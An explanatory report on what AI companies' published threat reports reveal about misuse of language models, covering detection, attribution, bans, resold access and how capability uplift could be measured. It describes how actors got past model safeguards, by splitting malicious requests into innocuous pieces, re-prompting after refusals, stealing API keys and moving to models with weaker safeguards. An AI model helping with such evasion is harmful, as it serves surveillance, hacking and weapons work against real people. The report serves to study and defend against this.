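# What disrupted and unsuccessful attempts to misuse AI models reveal about threats

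## How AI companies find and report misuse

Large language models are computer programs that write text and code in response to instructions. Some people who use models from OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) want help breaking into computer networks, running covert propaganda or scamming people. A company that catches such a user normally closes the account. Since February 2024, several companies have also published threat reports, which describe the misuse they found and acted on.

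The same field uses the term "threat actor" for any person or group behind a harmful operation, including spies, organised criminals and lone activists. Threat reports provide much of the public evidence on how threat actors use AI, and therefore on how much AI adds to what they could do without it. Some of the reported operations failed or reached almost nobody, while others did real damage before anyone intervened. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on what the company could observe.

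### What a provider can see

With a hosted model, the weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the model work) stay on the provider's servers. Users send text to the model through a website, an app or an API, which lets other software make requests directly. The provider therefore handles every prompt and every output. It also holds account data, such as the user's email address, phone number, payment details, network address and the hours when they work.

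Small details can help investigators work out who is behind an account. In the October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), investigators connected a cluster of accounts to known hacking groups. One clue was an email address that someone had used to register with ChatGPT and had reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or access. Users also reveal who they are in conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian propagandists who hid behind foreign phone numbers and VPNs (services that mask where a user connects from) but told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

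AI companies can't directly see what happens to a model's output after it leaves their service. Anthropic's investigators can watch someone plan a propaganda campaign and draft the posts, but Anthropic wrote that their visibility "ends once it's live". After that, they search the public web or rely on journalists and data from other platforms. Fraud is even harder for OpenAI to assess because the victims and the money are both outside its service. In one romance scam, its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, which suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify that figure.

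Account data can also identify the wrong person. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and use them to run their own work. To the provider, the activity then appears to come from the customer. One hacker in Anthropic's 2026 cases did this for a month.

How much the provider can see also depends on whether people use the model as a chatbot or as an agent. A chatbot answers a question, and the person then acts on the answer outside the provider's view. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can repeatedly run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. Orchestration means using an agent to plan and carry out a chain of steps in this way while people choose the goals and review the results. The model can pick its next step only if the software sends it the result of the last one, so a hosted agent gives its provider something close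 to a running log of the operation.

In 2025 OpenAI could list the pieces of code that a Russian-speaking malware developer had asked for, but could not verify what the developer did with them. In 2026 Anthropic could report that a hacker who used Claude to manage a set of agents had broken into at least 14 of 42 targets. Much of the apparent increase in seriousness between the two years comes from agents being able to do more than chatbots, but part of it may come from the companies being able to observe more of what attackers did.

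This system doesn't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without the developer seeing how they are used. A case from February 2026 offers rare evidence of such use. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. These suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway and that the wider effort used AI models running locally, especially Chinese ones.

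### From signal to published case

No company can have people read every conversation, so detection usually starts with classifiers, programs that score activity for signs of forbidden use. Anthropic trains its systems to pick up signals produced by planning a campaign, choosing its targets and writing its material. But a lot of harmful work looks ordinary. OpenAI says "a meaningful share" of threat activity falls in what it calls a gray zone of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or building a website, that could be innocent or not depending on who is asking. Its investigators therefore give more weight to patterns in an actor's behavior over time than to single exchanges.

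Some investigations start with outside tips. In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations, which are deceptive efforts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and the other two through tips. One tip came from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that tracks the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform.

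Human investigators then take over, and they may uncover much more than the activity that was first flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. Another clue was a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call that coalition the traffic-light coalition, so the phrase very likely came from a machine translation. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts and for none of the website's articles, but those posts were enough for investigators to uncover the rest of the operation.

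Analysts then make an attribution, a judgement about who is responsible, and state their confidence in it using phrases that intelligence agencies also use. OpenAI judged that the think-tank accounts "very likely originated in Russia", but could not determine how the operators there were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who appeared to represent the institute. Anthropic linked one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. It had only low confidence that another actor, who was recruiting informants on Uyghurs in Syria, was a contractor for Chinese state security. Sometimes a company does not name who is responsible. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-language accounts whose behaviour fitted what the industry knows of North Korean hackers, but declined to make the attribution itself.

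Readers need to check which claim a report is confident about, because it is not always who was responsible. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a software flaw. Google's analysts did not think the model was Gemini, so they had no prompts to examine. They inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score for the flaw. That is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the code, but it cannot show how much of the work the criminals could have done without one.

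Once investigators are sure enough, the company bans the accounts, which is quick to do but easy to get around. One actor in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expected the people involved to try again, so it built new detection based on how the operation behaved. Google disables accounts and other assets and, according to SecurityBrief US, also feeds what it learns into its models' safety systems. The companies then pass identifying details to one another, to other platforms and sometimes to the authorities. For example, Anthropic's published account of one influence operation in 2025 allowed OpenAI to recognise an actor it had disrupted the year before.

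Most misuse never reaches the last step, publication. Anthropic wrote that the September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified, so they are not a representative sample of misuse in general.

### Labels, attack stages and traces

Each company names threat actors in its own way. Anthropic gives actors it has seen abusing AI a GTG number, short for Generative Threat Group. Google uses UNC, short for "uncategorised", for a cluster of activity that its analysts have not yet matched to an established group. It uses APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", for groups it knows well and usually ties to a state. OpenAI gives operations nicknames, often puns. It called one "Silver Lining Playbook" because the front company had "Nimbus" in its name.

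Publishers sometimes use different names for the same people, so adding up labels from several publishers will count some people twice. For example, OpenAI noted that one set of its banned accounts matched activity that the security firm Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and another firm, Volexity, calls UTA0388.

Cyberattacks follow a fairly standard order, which defenders call the kill chain. Attackers start with reconnaissance, finding out what systems a target runs and who works there. They then gain initial access, perhaps with a stolen password. Inside the network, they extend their reach and set up ways to get back in later. Finally, they collect the data they want and copy it out, a step known as exfiltration. Criminals may then demand a ransom.

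MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed public catalogue called ATT&CK. It lists tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given point) and the techniques that serve each one, and it gives investigators at different companies a common vocabulary. OpenAI sorted its 2025 cyber cases into a related set of categories for language models, such as "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity", and linked to a Microsoft post from February 2024. This kind of mapping shows where in an attack the model was used, but not how much difference it made.

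Many threat reports also list indicators of compromise, which are traces that let other defenders recognise the same actor, such as a network address, a web domain or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. For influence operations, the list is usually made up of fake news sites and social media handles. A good indicator can be more useful than a long narrative. Anthropic, for example, used one technical identifier to tie roughly 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account. But actors can replace most of these indicators, and can do so quickly with an AI agent.

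### Who publishes

OpenAI's first threat report, published in February 2024 alongside one from Microsoft, covered state-affiliated hackers. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish such reports, and by October 2025 the company had reported on more than 40 networks. For a while it grouped many cases into each report, with ten in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. Since then it has also published shorter reports on one or two operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* came out in June 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published that September, covered a newer kind of abuse in which someone uses one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another without permission. The latest, OpenAI's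 *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, was published on 8 October and covered one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign.

Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's unit for tracking hackers, published its first study of Gemini misuse in January 2025. It updated the study that November and added an instalment in February 2026 covering the last quarter of 2025. Later subtitles suggest a trend towards more autonomous misuse. The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", and the 16 November edition was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

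Google's evidence differs in kind from the other two companies' because it draws on Google's own research and the casework of Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that organisations call in after a break-in, as well as activity on Gemini. Google can therefore see some attacks from the victim's side, including attacks that used someone else's model.

Anthropic began publishing misuse reports in March 2025 and released more that August and November. Its September 2026 report is the broadest, covering seven areas of harm. The cases in that report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, so the record mostly concerns models less capable than the company's best.

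| Publisher and date | Period, where stated | Harm areas | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | | Influence, cyber, scams, deceptive job-seeking | 10 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | | Cyber, scams, influence, state surveillance | 7 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | | Scams, influence, targeting of US persons | 7 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | | Influence | 2 |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | | Influence | 1 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | From early July 2026 | Distillation | 1 |
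| OpenAI, October 2026 | | Influence | 2 |
| Google, November 2025 | Since January 2025 | Malware, evasion of safeguards | Arranged by theme |
| Google, February 2026 | October to December 2025 | Reconnaissance, phishing, malware | Arranged by theme |
| Google, May 2026 | Since February 2026 | Cyber, influence, attacks on AI suppliers | Arranged by theme |
| Google, September 2026 | Since May 2026 | Cyber, including intrusions by agents | Several intrusions |
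| Google, November 2026 | | Cyber, with a focus on agents | Includes one self-running attack framework |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | December 2025 to August 2026 | Cyber, influence, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, distillation | 9 influence operations, at least 6 cyber actors, others |

The early reports were reassuring. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the operations had gained no significant audience from the company's services. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, explained in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, getting anyone credible to spread what they produced. Reports on hackers usually described "productivity gains", meaning that models saved them time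 on things they already knew how to do.

That judgement was about the models and actors of 2024, and it held for some of the 2025 cases too. As late as October 2025, OpenAI had found no evidence that its models gave hackers new offensive capabilities. A month later, Google reported the first malware it had found that used a language model while running, and Joyce wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers had moved past using AI solely for productivity. Anthropic documented a largely autonomous hacking campaign in the same month. By September 2026, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, was telling reporters to assume that every threat actor used AI in some way and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. CyberInsider described a criminal who had used a team of agents to build and launch a large password-stealing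 operation in under six hours. Two months after that, the framework that Markovic (2026) described in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* attacked, with no human input, known software flaws that already had fixes.

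## What "disrupted" and "unsuccessful" mean

Threat reports use the word "disrupted" for operations that ended in very different ways. In the weapons chapter of its September 2026 report, Anthropic defined the word to mean "we banned every account we could link to the actor" and said this had shut down the whole operation. That claim doesn't fit the chapter's first case, a weapons team that had already built engineering tools it could use without Claude. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic said it had disrupted the maker of a surveillance system that kept running after the ban.

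A ban is something the company did. To judge how dangerous an operation was, readers also need to know what the actor had achieved by then and what they could still do afterwards. The published cases have five main outcomes:

- The model refused to help.
- The company banned the actor before the operation launched.
- The operation ran but achieved little.
- The operation harmed people before anyone stopped it.
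- The company banned the actor, but the operation or the product carried on.

One operation can have several of these outcomes, since actors make many requests and often have more than one goal.

### When the model refuses

A refusal shows what somebody wanted from a model, but not whether they got it another way. Anthropic describes an Iranian threat actor, GTG-30006, who built phishing pages and spyware for use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the actor's openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller pieces that looked harmless, and the actor got a Windows program that could log keystrokes, take screenshots and copy passwords saved in a browser. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic did not see the actor use Claude to run live attacks with the spyware.

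Other actors asked again after a refusal. Claude refused when a user linked to Chinese public security asked it to process a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to control. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked consistently, and that in a related case Claude had complied over many sessions. Actors can also proceed without the model. The campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

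Refusals can also alert investigators to activity beyond the blocked request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. It also mentioned a military research institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm, and such research can also lead to vaccines. The case showed that researchers in places where Anthropic offers no service wanted its models enough to go around the restrictions.

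### Early bans and small results

An early ban has the best chance of preventing harm, but it leaves little evidence of how much harm there would have been. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Investigators linked the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The system was still a pilot. The account had also produced more than 255 fake online personas, which Anthropic did not think anyone had used.

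Most of the evidence suggesting that this system was dangerous comes from sources other than the work done on Claude. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure, found in leaked files of the Colombian military, that advertised fake accounts for infiltrating private chat groups and later stages that included breaking into people's devices. The work on Claude closely matched the early stages in the brochure, but Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets. A sales brochure is reasonable evidence of what a company intends to sell but weaker evidence that the product works.

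A poor result is more informative when an operation has run long enough to have had a chance to succeed. Anthropic tied roughly 70 news sites to a single account. The sites belonged to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that also ran more than 250 fake accounts that commented on their stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic put the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread beyond their own accounts.

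The network probably failed to build an audience for reasons other than Anthropic's ban. Its sites were publishing by 11 September 2025, and the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so the network had nearly three months, and perhaps much longer, to find readers. These dates don't support Anthropic's statement that it stopped the network early, before it could build an audience. This matters for judging the threat, because a similar network might also fail if nobody banned it.

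### When a ban comes too late

The French-speaking hacker who broke into at least 14 organisations did harm before being banned. According to Anthropic, the hacker stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data from political parties, media outlets and companies that served them. About 140,000 of the stolen records included people's political opinions. The hacker then built an anonymously hosted search service where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. The ban could not recover the data, and Anthropic did not report that the search service had gone offline. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, also did much of their damage before Anthropic banned them.

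These cases are the best evidence of danger because nobody has to guess whether the operations would have worked. But they don't show how much of the damage the hackers could have done without AI.

A ban can also leave intact what an actor has already built. Lakana 360 is a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, relied on the model for most of the engineering. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators and roughly 25 million SIM cards. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can write a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic said that the consultant designed it to get around a legal requirement for court orders. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition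 figures, so the possible harm is serious.

The platform runs on the customer's own computers and uses local AI models to write its dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant and said that this stopped the design work on Claude but not the deployment. The agency can still use the software, though it may now find it harder to repair or extend.

In both the S2T and Lakana cases, someone used Claude to build surveillance software for a customer, but the cases differed in how far the work had got when the ban came. Software that a model helped to write usually doesn't need that model to run. Some businesses, however, depend on a model from day to day. A China-based company used Claude to carry on conversations as thousands of fake people on its dating apps, so losing Claude would have stopped those conversations until the company switched to another model.

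### Reasoning from near misses

A near miss is an attempt that could have caused serious harm but failed or was stopped first. Near misses are worth studying because the next attempt may succeed. But they are easy to misread, since the harm is hypothetical and the company that reports the attempt often takes credit for preventing that harm.

Let *p* be the chance that the attempt would have succeeded if nobody had intervened, *q* the chance that it can still succeed after the intervention, and *H* the harm that success would cause. The intervention reduces the expected harm by (*p* − *q*) × *H*. Threat reports almost never give enough information to estimate these quantities numerically, but they often show which of them is in doubt.

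#### The AI-developed zero-day

A zero-day is a software flaw the developer doesn't know about, so no fix exists when attackers start using it. In May 2026 Google described a plan by several prominent criminals to exploit one on a large scale. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, and the criminals had working code that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check many services make after a password. Google linked this exploit to an AI model by the style of its code.

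Google found the exploit before the planned attacks and worked with the software's developer to disclose the flaw. It wrote that this "may have prevented its use". The caution is sensible, because nobody outside the group knows how close the criminals were to starting. The exploit also worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. That would have limited the number of victims, though perhaps not by much, since criminals often have stolen passwords, which is why organisations use two-factor authentication. So both *p* and *H* are uncertain here.

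The intervention was unusually strong, even though Google had no account to ban. A software fix protects everyone who installs it from every attacker who knows about the flaw, while a ban affects only people whose accounts the company can recognise.

Fixing the flaw does not, however, remove the method that found it. Many automated security tools look for crashes or badly handled input, but this flaw was a mistake in logic. The developer had built in an assumption about what the software could trust, and the code otherwise appeared to work. Google argued that language models are increasingly good at noticing contradictions between what a developer intended and what the code does. If so, the criminals can look for other flaws in the same way. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. Google said its own AI agent, Big Sleep, had helped to find a different flaw that attackers were about to use,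 in time for the company to stop them.

#### The rocket test in Yemen

A team in northern Yemen, which Anthropic calls GTG-87001, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once and giving them separate roles such as writing and reviewing code. The safeguards blocked many requests but not all.

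The team test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Anthropic inferred this because the team returned to Claude within hours to try to work out what had gone wrong. The team still had access at that point, so the ban did not contribute to the failure. Anthropic did not report a cause.

The failed test offers little reassurance, because rocket builders expect some tests to fail and use the results to improve the next version, and this team had a model to help with the diagnosis. The test also shows that the programme had got as far as firing real hardware, which is much stronger evidence than ambitions described to a chatbot. The longer-range missiles are more doubtful, because Anthropic could see only a small part of the programme and has no evidence that the team ever fielded a working weapon.

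The ban came later and took away the team's AI engineers. The team kept its hardware and expertise, and Anthropic found evidence that the team had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline. In this case the gap between *p* and *q* may be small. The ban probably slowed the work, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much.

#### Thirty AI companies in four days

Whether an attempt was "unsuccessful" also depends on which goal is meant. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, used to attack hotel booking and financial technology companies. The actor stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it through extortion or a sale. Later the actor turned to the AI industry and tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its credentials, including keys for models from several providers. The actor then switched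 to using the stolen keys to run attacks.

GTG-50020 then used the same infrastructure to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one technique to each. The stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Anthropic said that the actor never got into Anthropic's own systems and that every stolen key came from a customer.

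This is moderately good news for the security of the unreleased model. Someone who fails by a dozen routes has tested the defences much more thoroughly than someone who fails once, though a better-resourced attacker might find another way in. The attack did succeed against the vendor that lost its keys. Anthropic did not say how many of the other companies were breached, so the overall damage is unknown. The speed also matters, because an attacker who can try thirty companies in four days needs only a few attempts to succeed.

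### What banned actors did next

Some actors came back after being exposed. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian influence operation that the company had first exposed in October 2024. The people behind it appeared to work for a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for Russian businesses. They used ChatGPT again to write articles and video scripts, and published on websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets as before. A TikTok account that used their scripts was already showing an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia in January 2025, about three months after the first report, so any break was short.

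The operation did change. Its first version used an unusually large number of AI-generated images, but VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found that the number had fallen drastically since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. The operators also made videos with other companies' AI tools, which OpenAI could not identify, and in some cases used ChatGPT to write the instructions for those tools. Exposure seems to have had some effect on how the operators worked, but they also replaced part of what they lost.

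Their audience was small. The main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most popular post had four retweets. The newsreader did better on YouTube, where 50 videos collected about 255,000 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had picked them up.

The ban may not explain these weak results, because the first version of Stop News may not have done much better. OpenAI originally put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because it seemed to have partnered with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered that rating to Category Two. Publishing the case had helped outsiders correct OpenAI's assessment.

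The biology platform exposed by the blocked chikungunya request recovered even faster. Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026, and partners helped take down the networks that hid its users' locations. The operator was back within days. Within weeks, it was working from new accounts under new identities and had changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The chikungunya work also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

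Large organisations can prepare for bans. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning as training material for its own models. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from the whole campaign between May and July 2026.

### The trade in stolen and resold access

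Actors who can't or don't want to keep opening accounts can buy access from someone else. Some sellers register accounts in bulk under false identities. Others steal accounts or API keys from paying customers, which the security industry calls LLMjacking. Google found state-linked hackers experimenting with tools that pool many accounts behind a single connection, so that losing one account makes little difference.

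Attackers now search systematically for AI access to steal. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers an operation that researchers at Pillar Security recorded between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers used honeypots, decoy systems built to attract attackers, and logged 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The attacks came from a supply chain that searched for exposed AI systems, checked which ones worked and sold the access. Because the targets were decoys, these figures show how hard people are looking for access, but not how much real access they obtained.

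Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* mentions one organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before anyone contained the fraud.

Buyers pay little. Okta, which sells login security, found access for sale at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price. Google's John Hultquist told the *Financial Times* of discounts as high as 97%, according to 龙 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*, a Chinese-language account of the interview. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost about $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account.

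However, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported Google's finding that average marketplace prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026. Bans may be making access scarcer, but growing demand could equally explain the increase, and Google found that demand had also risen sharply. The discounts and free replacements suggest that supply is still plentiful. The price increase is therefore weak evidence that bans work, and even the higher price is low compared with what a successful extortion can earn.

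An actor who buys access in this market also risks getting a worse model than expected and handing their passwords and plans to other criminals. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic pointed out that the service was not cheap either. The group's software also stole customers' real Anthropic credentials, which it sold to other resellers.

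### Whether bans only move misuse elsewhere

These cases give some support to the view that bans merely push misuse from one account or company to another. Replacement accounts are cheap, and the biology platform recovered within days. Some actors have an alternative running before anyone bans them. For example, a Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences had already connected it to a model on a private network.

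But moving to a worse alternative does hinder misuse. Anthropic found a researcher outside the US who was using Claude to plan experiments on how a dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest still available. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help, well below what a stronger model could have offered.

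The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. It moved to an older Claude model and the leading model of another American company. Anthropic reported that Zhipu's employees chose these models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. One company's restrictions prevent much less misuse if a rival's equally capable model will do the same task.

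In both cases, the safeguards on the stronger models hindered actors more than the bans did. Actors who lost an account often opened another and carried on as before, while those who met strong safeguards had to settle for something else. The evidence is only a handful of cases from a company with an interest in showing that its safeguards work, but it suggests that what an unknown user can get a provider's best models to do matters more than how many accounts the provider closes.

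Delay is harder to assess. It matters most when timing is important, for example before an election or while a software developer is preparing a fix. A few days' interruption matters much less to a research programme that will last for years. Threat reports seldom state how long an actor was out of action. The known return times, from days for the biology platform to at most about three months for Stop News, cover only actors who returned and were recognised.

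Exposure may be the most lasting benefit. An actor gains little by changing accounts if several companies know how it behaves. OpenAI's tip about a repeat offender, for instance, led Anthropic to an operation posting fake grassroots opinion in Kenya. Publication also lets outsiders check things that an AI company can't, as VIGINUM did with the supposed British partners of Stop News.

Yet a ban also means the company loses information. While the Yemeni team was using Claude, Anthropic could see that it had tested a rocket and was trying to fix it. Once the team moves to its offline tools, Anthropic can no longer see its work. The company therefore can't tell from silence after a ban whether an actor has given up or moved to a model the company can't see. This is not a good reason to let a weapons programme keep using Claude.

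## What capability uplift is and how it could be measured

Banning a threat actor from a model hurts them only if the model was giving them something they can't easily get elsewhere. Researchers call this advantage uplift, which is what an actor achieves with a model minus what the same actor would have achieved with the best available alternative.

*U* = *R*(with the model) − *R*(best alternative)

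*R* is whatever result matters, such as the number of victims, the money stolen or the hours of work saved. *R*(best alternative) is the baseline.

Suppose a hacker working alone can attack 50 companies a month, and 2% of the attempts succeed. The hacker can expect 50 × 0.02 = 1 victim a month. If a model takes over the routine work and the hacker attacks 500 companies a month with the same methods and success rate, the expected number of victims rises to 10. If the hacker's best alternative was to carry on alone, the uplift is nine victims a month. The chance of getting at least one victim in a month also increases, from about 64% to almost 100%, if each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

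Uplift can also be negative. In *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, Coker (2026) reported that Selena Larson, a researcher at the security firm Proofpoint, thought relying on AI had led attackers to make lots of mistakes and saw little evidence of more sophisticated attacks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. But mistakes alone don't make uplift negative. If AI halved a hacker's success rate from 2% to 1% but allowed 500 attacks instead of 50, there would be five victims instead of one.

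### Choosing the baseline

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", which makes the baseline an actor with no AI. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a strong model that has safeguards with a weaker one that has none. It defines misuse uplift as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes using the strong model, minus the share the weak model completes when asked directly.

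The choice can change the answer a great deal. The table below lists four possible alternatives for the hacker, again with invented numbers. In every row, the hacker gets 10 victims a month with the hosted model.

| Alternative to the hosted model | Expected victims a month | Uplift from the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 targets at 2% = 1 | 9 |
| A weaker model | 100 targets at 2% = 2 | 8 |
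| A hired expert | 150 targets at 4% = 6 | 4 |
| A strong open-weight model | 400 targets at 2% = 8 | 2 |

If the hacker can use all four alternatives, the uplift is two, because the open-weight model is the best of them. If the hacker can't get any other model to work and can't afford an expert, the uplift is nine. So the same model can give different uplift to two people who carry out the same attack.

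Now that this hacker has AI, defenders should expect nine more victims. The provider could prevent at most two of them by banning the hacker, however good its detection is.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, gives some evidence of how strong the open-weight baseline has become. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

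An actor who lost access to Opus 4.6 in the summer of 2026 could therefore have used the open model to replace much of what Opus 4.6 offered for short tasks, but would still have needed powerful computers or a company willing to host the model. AISI also cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will catch up with the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

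It is harder to compare a model with a hired expert. AISI estimated that one of its tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at an illustrative $100 an hour. A long run on the same kind of test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the attack. A criminal also has to find an expert who is willing to break the law and can keep quiet. An intelligence agency already employs such people, so a model may mostly help it run more operations at once.

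### Speed, scale, depth and novelty

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Scale is how many targets an actor can handle. Depth is roughly how far the actor gets with each target, for example whether they can understand an unfamiliar system well enough to find the valuable data.

Each of these measures still needs a baseline. Anthropic reported that one data thief went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. That figure doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI, because a skilled hacker without a model might have needed several days or only four hours.

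OpenAI used a different test, novelty, in October 2025. It wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and do not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given a Russian-speaking malware developer anything unavailable from public sources. It judged that a Chinese-language phishing group had mainly wanted "incremental efficiency" in work the group was already doing.

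The baseline in this test is publicly available information, which is sensible for finding out whether a model taught someone a new method of attack but leaves out labour. Public manuals might explain every technique that the hacker in the example used against the first 50 companies, but without the model the hacker would still have to do the work of attacking another 450. In that case, OpenAI's test would conclude that the model provided "no novel capability", even though it helped the hacker reach ten times as many victims.

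Real attacks seem to follow this pattern. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covered research released around that summer's Black Hat security conference. The research found that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks without replacing the methods defenders already faced. Anthropic gave the spying campaign it disrupted in November 2025 the maximum score on its risk scale, though the attackers used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors did.

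The success rate in the example may fall as the number of targets grows. A hacker probably starts with the easiest targets, and a campaign against 500 companies is more likely to alert defenders, who can then warn one another. These are good reasons to expect fewer than 10 victims, but the success rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.2% to cancel out the gain.

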